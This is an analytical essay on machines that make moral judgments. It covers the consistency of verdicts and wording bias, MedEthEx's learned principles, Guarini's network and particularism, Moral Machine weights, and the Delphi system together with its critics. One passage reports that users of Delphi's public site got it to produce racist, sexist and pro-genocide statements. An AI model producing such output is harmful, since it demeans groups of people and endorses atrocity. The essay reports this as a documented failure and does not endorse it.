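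A system that abstains on close cases needs a way to recognise them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of the original stories to each model 15 times and found that verdicts were more likely to flip after an alteration when the repeated answers varied more, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. The fitted chance of a flip was 35% to 55% for stories with varied answers, but still 15% to 25% for stories with almost no variation. A system that abstains only when repeated answers disagree will therefore miss many verdicts that an alteration would flip.

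Training a model to abstain is also difficult, because fine-tuned models often chose a coin toss in the wrong kidney-allocation cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests training models to match the distribution of people's answers instead of predicting single choices.

### Averaging out the wording

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence on wording, having tested ten models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. When "yes" was listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning almost always said no to both in its usable answers.

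Huang describes the effect with a formula. Let θ be how strongly the model favours an action, from −1 to 1, m the push from the wording, and s how gradually its answers change as θ moves away from zero. The probability that it endorses the action is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ ± m)/s),

with plus for one wording and minus for the other. As an illustration, let m and s both be 0.2. When θ is 0, the model endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. When θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The same push that decides a close case hardly affects a clear one.

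Averaging the results from the two wordings gives 50% for the close case, which correctly identifies it as a tie. Taking the majority of five answers to a single wording would make the verdicts look steadier but depend even more on the wording. The majority would endorse the action 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other.

A balanced pair of questions can still fail to reveal a bias. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when the options were "yes" and "no". When neutral labels replaced those words, it favoured whichever label meant agreement by 0.42, where 1 is the largest possible bias. Reasoning reduced this to 0.22.

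Asking for a decision in free text worked better. The models received the two possible actions and wrote in their own words what they would do, and two other models recorded the decision. Both recorders found a clear decision in 97.5% of answers, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same answer. Huang recommends passing the few answers without a clear decision to someone else instead of forcing a choice. Free text did much worse in the forum study, probably in part because nobody asked those models for a decision. A builder should ask for a decision but let the model answer in free text.

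These remedies assume that the model identifies the same moral features each time. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs (2026)* offers some evidence that larger models do. Adding irrelevant text to cases barely changed the morally relevant features that eight models listed, though it changed a much smaller model's lists more. The larger models' verdicts may therefore flip more often because of how the models weigh the features or fit the verdict to the question than because they identify different features, but the study did not test this.

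### Whether perfect consistency is desirable

A perfectly consistent system can be less accurate than an inconsistent one. For example, on 100 pairs of similar cases, a system that is right about both cases in 80 pairs and wrong about both in the other 20 would have an accuracy of 80% and a flip rate of zero. A system that is right about both cases in 80 pairs and wrong about only one case in each of the other 20 would have an accuracy of 90% and a flip rate of 20%.

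The second system's builder can also use the conflicts to find errors, because each conflicting pair contains one. If the builder removes each conflict by picking one of the two verdicts at random and applying it to both cases, the expected accuracy stays at 90%, but the mistakes now come in matching pairs that no consistency test can find. It is better to find out which verdict is wrong before making the two agree.

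Consistency still matters for fairness. If two patients have equal claims and one loses because of a clerk's phrasing, that patient has a complaint even if the system is right more often than other systems. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a similar concern about models that reward people for presenting their story well. A consistent mistake is also easier to correct once someone notices it, because changing one rule corrects every case.

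Equal treatment can produce different outcomes. If two patients have equal claims, a fair lottery gives each the same chance, though it may favour one today and the other tomorrow. A builder who uses lotteries should therefore compare the chances the system assigns rather than the winners, and record which verdicts came from a draw.

Some responses to context are appropriate. Blandfort and colleagues note that a model should respond to credible evidence and to its user's needs, but not to social pressure or manipulation. They also suggest that a model may be better if it is easier to push away from a discriminatory choice than towards one. Such a model would fail a test that requires equal resistance in both directions. They leave open how a builder should decide which unequal responses to accept.

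## What the systems are said to show about morality

Many builders think their systems reveal something about morality. Their claims may concern how people judge, what a model has learned, or what is right, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A model might, for example, tend to give kidneys to patients with children. Surveys of a representative group could show that people favour parents, and experiments that change only the number of children could show that the model does too. Neither would show that parents ought to come first, because that requires a moral argument.

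### Principles discovered from cases

MedEthEx grew out of a problem in W. D. Ross's moral theory. Ross lists seven duties, including keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm, but offers only intuition for deciding which takes priority when they conflict. People can therefore excuse almost anything by claiming that the duty that supports it matters most. Anderson and colleagues hold that a good theory should be consistent, answer every dilemma, be possible to follow and agree with expert ethicists' intuitions. They think Ross's theory can fail all four requirements without a decision procedure.

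The rule that MedEthEx learned is a procedure for deciding one dilemma, refused treatment. Anderson and colleagues say that it supports reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. They say it also supports Ross's view that the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good. The best argument for both claims is that nobody programmed the rule. Ethicists judged particular cases, and from those judgments the algorithm produced a general statement that other people can read and dispute.

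However, the builders had supplied much of the result before the learning began. They took the separation of harm from benefit from Ross, and they had already endorsed his ranking of the two. Their autonomy scale graded a fully autonomous refusal differently from a doubtful one, and this distinction decides most of the cases.

The four training cases don't even settle whether harm outranks benefit. Consider a rule that treats them equally. If a refusal is not fully autonomous, add up how far trying again is ahead on harm and on benefit, and try again if the total is at least 4. Otherwise, accept the refusal. The rule gives these answers:

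| Refused treatment | Fully autonomous? | Harm + benefit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Yes | Not needed | Accept |
| Medicine for a virus | No | 0 + 2 = 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy | No | 2 + 2 = 4 | Try again |
| Facial surgery | No | 0 + 4 = 4 | Try again |

All four match the training verdicts. The equal-weight rule differs from MedEthEx's in only one of the 18 possible cases, a doubtful refusal that would lead to moderate harm but no loss of quality of life. In that case, MedEthEx's answer is to try again. Anderson and colleagues accept that answer, and their support for Ross's ranking depends on it.

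The grades are also a problem. Dying a few months early counted as a moderate harm, while relief from the symptoms of a virus counted as a moderate benefit. If moderate harms outweigh moderate benefits on this scale, this may be because the harms were bigger. The chemotherapy case also counts the lost months twice, once as a harm and once as a missed benefit.

Ross's ranking may not apply to these cases. Anderson and colleagues explain it by the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. The agent causes the harm in that example, but a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of treatment does not cause the infection or the cancer. MedEthEx in effect compares preventing harm with improving someone's life, and both are ways of helping.

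MedEthEx carried out only half of the method of reflective equilibrium. People who use the method sometimes keep a principle and give up a verdict that conflicts with it. Inductive logic programming, which MedEthEx used, has to fit every verdict it receives, so a conflicting verdict can only change the principle. GenEth comes closer to the full method, because an ethicist who learns that two verdicts conflict can withdraw one.

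To test the method properly, researchers could record how often ethicists change a verdict because of a learned principle, and whether groups that start with different verdicts end up with similar principles. To test Ross's ranking as a description of human judgment, they could present people with harms and benefits of equal size. Even clear results would show only what ethicists believe, and it would still take moral argument to decide whether they are right.

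### Classification without stated principles

Particularism is the view that no general principle fixes right and wrong. In *A particularistic moral mind*, Marrone (2021) criticises the version defended by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, which holds that acting morally is not a matter of applying principles. On this view, a feature that counts against one action may count for another. Other philosophers asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. Dancy suggested that neural networks might provide an answer, because they learn from examples without any moral rules.

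Guarini's network seems to fit this suggestion. It learned to classify cases of killing and letting die, including cases it had not seen, although nobody gave it a principle. *Rules*, a philosophical essay on whether morality is based on rules, similarly argues that other animals have moral norms and punish those who break them, but have no language in which to state a rule.

These examples support the claim that a creature or machine can sort cases without stating a rule, but not the claim that no rule describes the sorting. Guarini distinguishes two ways of reading a rule such as "killing is wrong". As a total standard, it means that every killing is wrong, whatever else is true. As a contributory standard, it means that killing always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. He argues that his network is best understood as following contributory standards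 that nobody wrote down.

He tested this by giving the trained network incomplete cases. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. He then replaced the killing with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this action as permissible. Killing therefore seemed to count against an action, and freedom from a burden seemed to count in its favour.

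When a case involved both killing and freedom from a burden, the network always classified the action as impermissible. Yet in the hidden units, one such case was closer to the permissible cases as a group than to the impermissible ones. According to Guarini, freedom from the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, and the reverse is true at the output. If the network treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why its two parts have opposing effects.

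Guarini also argues more generally that if features had no constant tendency at all, old cases would provide no guidance about new ones, and a learner would have to store every verdict separately. Dancy recognises this problem and allows features a default tendency that the context can reverse. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can list the exceptions briefly enough for people to reason with them. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also questions whether neural networks help Dancy's case.

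The network can't settle that disagreement. Its cases combine a few fixed phrases, while particularists are concerned with the endless variety of real situations. Some general principles were also implicit in the training data. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the first version of the network learned from 22 cases, usually paired with a copy in which Jack and Jill had swapped places. The builder thus taught the network that it doesn't matter which of the two does the killing.

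Guarini acknowledges that the network only classifies cases and does no reasoning or reflection. He also says that his analysis is preliminary and that a different measure of distance might make different cases neighbours. He knows of no experiments that show which measure matches people's sense of moral similarity.

For human judgment, he relies on examples instead. In one, a man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and many people will die unless he moves. Killing him to save them seems morally closer to wounding him badly than to asking him to push harder. If the need to save lives cancelled the objection to killing, killing him and asking him to push harder should seem morally alike. Readers who share this intuition have some reason to think that the objection to killing remains even when killing is justified.

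People's verdicts would support particularism about human judgment if a feature repeatedly switched between counting for and against an option, and no short list of conditions predicted when. The kidney interviews found only milder exceptions, such as ignoring dependents unless the children or the patient were young, which are simple enough to state in one sentence. A network's success at copying verdicts can't establish particularism about what is right, because the verdicts may be wrong.

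### A few weights for common judgment

Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine answers suggests that common moral judgment is fairly simple, since a small set of weights predicted both people's choices and which dilemmas took them longer. Response times are evidence about how people decide as well as what they choose.

Different ways of thinking can produce the same choices. Suppose someone always saves the larger group and considers age only if the groups are the same size. This person never trades one consideration against the other, but a model that gives 10 points for each life and 1 point for being the younger group will reproduce every verdict. Response times may not distinguish this person from someone who does weigh the two considerations. The first may be slower when the groups are equal in size because they must also check age, and the second may be slower in the same cases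 because the scores are closest.

The weights summarize average verdicts well, though with gaps such as the one Agrawal and colleagues found in choices between people and animals. They conflict, as a description of how individuals think, with the thresholds and exceptions that people described in the kidney interviews. Researchers could learn more about how people reach their verdicts by asking for reasons or recording which facts people look at first.

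The survey may create some of the weights. Visitors to the Moral Machine site saw only a few facts about each group and had to choose. A weight for profession could mean that people think doctors' lives matter more, or that they had no other basis for choosing. Offering a coin flip in the driving dilemmas, as McElfresh and colleagues did in kidney allocation dilemmas, would help separate the two explanations.

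The weight a model assigns to a factor does not show that the factor should have that weight. Suppose a model shows that people's choices favour women, but the same people say that gender should not count. The model can reveal the conflict between their choices and their principle, but people have to decide which to revise.

### Delphi and learning from a million verdicts

Delphi is a bold test of the idea that a machine can learn moral judgment from examples, although it is not a narrow system. A user types in a situation, and Delphi replies with a short verdict such as "it's rude". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 1.7 million judgments from four existing datasets. The people who made the judgments were mainly educated, white Americans.

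Like MedEthEx's builders, Jiang and colleagues cite Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding the patterns in people's moral judgments by collecting their views on many cases. They see Delphi as a large-scale version of this. They started with examples because machines struggle to apply abstract rules that conflict, and because using other people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

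Delphi was 92.8% accurate on new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two general language models that are no longer current. The 92.8% appears to come from raters who judged whether 1,000 of its answers were plausible, a looser test than matching a person's answer. By an automatic measure, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data. This suggests that everyday moral judgments are quite regular, at least among the people who supplied them.

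The researchers also tested Delphi on 259 situations they wrote with varying amounts of context, and this test provides better evidence about the model. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. When added context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdicts always changed in the same direction, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases.

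According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the public website soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Jiang and colleagues report that it called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive.

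To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, most often those about people of low social status or from regions in conflict. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it disagreed with only 0.2%. The original wording can be read as a description of the world or as a moral claim, and Delphi may sometimes have treated it as a description.

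### Whether Delphi describes or prescribes

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task, not only to Delphi's mistakes. A survey describes what people think, but they argue that a machine that tells its user "it's wrong" is making a normative moral judgment, whatever its builders intend.

They illustrate the difference with a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess came close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and the average view may be a common prejudice. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the same hostility. Disagreement in the data is useful to someone describing a society, but a system meant to identify what is right can't treat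 both sides as correct.

Talat and colleagues also note that societies change their moral views through argument, as they did on slavery. A model trained on today's verdicts gives people nobody to argue with. It draws on the judgments of thousands of crowdworkers who neither know about its new verdicts nor answer for them, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy". An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that both Delphi and the Moral Machine assume a future that depends on automated moral judgment. They would instead make technology safe directly, as with a seat belt, which protects people without any understanding of ethics.

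Some criticisms concern the data. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is health advice. A high accuracy score therefore partly measures agreement about health, manners and religion.

Jiang and colleagues' 2025 paper answers the substance of the main objection. They say that Delphi predicts the judgments of particular American participants, and that publishing those judgments does not mean endorsing them. They describe Delphi as an experiment that is not ready to guide people's decisions, and say theorists and society should decide whether a better successor should ever give moral advice. They also cite research that finds important similarities between people's moral systems as a reason for optimism about teaching machines the points on which people widely agree.

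This reply works for a system that reports opinion. If Delphi's output were "most of the Americans we asked would call this rude", that would be a factual claim that a new survey could check. Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that any prediction of a moral verdict is a prescription. But Delphi's actual output is "it's rude", and Jiang and colleagues also use it to choose the more moral sentences in computer-written stories, where its predictions of what people think determine which sentences the system picks.

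Jiang and colleagues also go beyond description in their treatment of bias. If Delphi only had to predict what its participants thought, a prejudiced verdict that matched their views would be correct. The researchers count it as an error because they assume that all groups should have all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. There are good moral reasons for that standard, but it does not come from the survey data.

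Delphi's developers accept that examples are not enough. Rawls later wrote that ethics has to work "from both ends", with principles of justice correcting common opinion, and they built two versions of Delphi based on this idea. For the first, they collected people's corrections to Delphi's answers on the public website, mainly about race, gender and other identities. Further training on these corrections cut Delphi's disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

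The second version combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, judges each part and several paraphrases, applies the rules, and marks every contradiction. It then looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts. Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the combined system rated it wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions designed to make Delphi err, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

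Somebody had to choose Gert's rules, so this version brings back the researchers' own moral judgment, which learning from examples was meant to minimise. It also makes that judgment easier to challenge, because a critic can see which rule affected a verdict and argue for changing it. The researchers still decide whether to do so.
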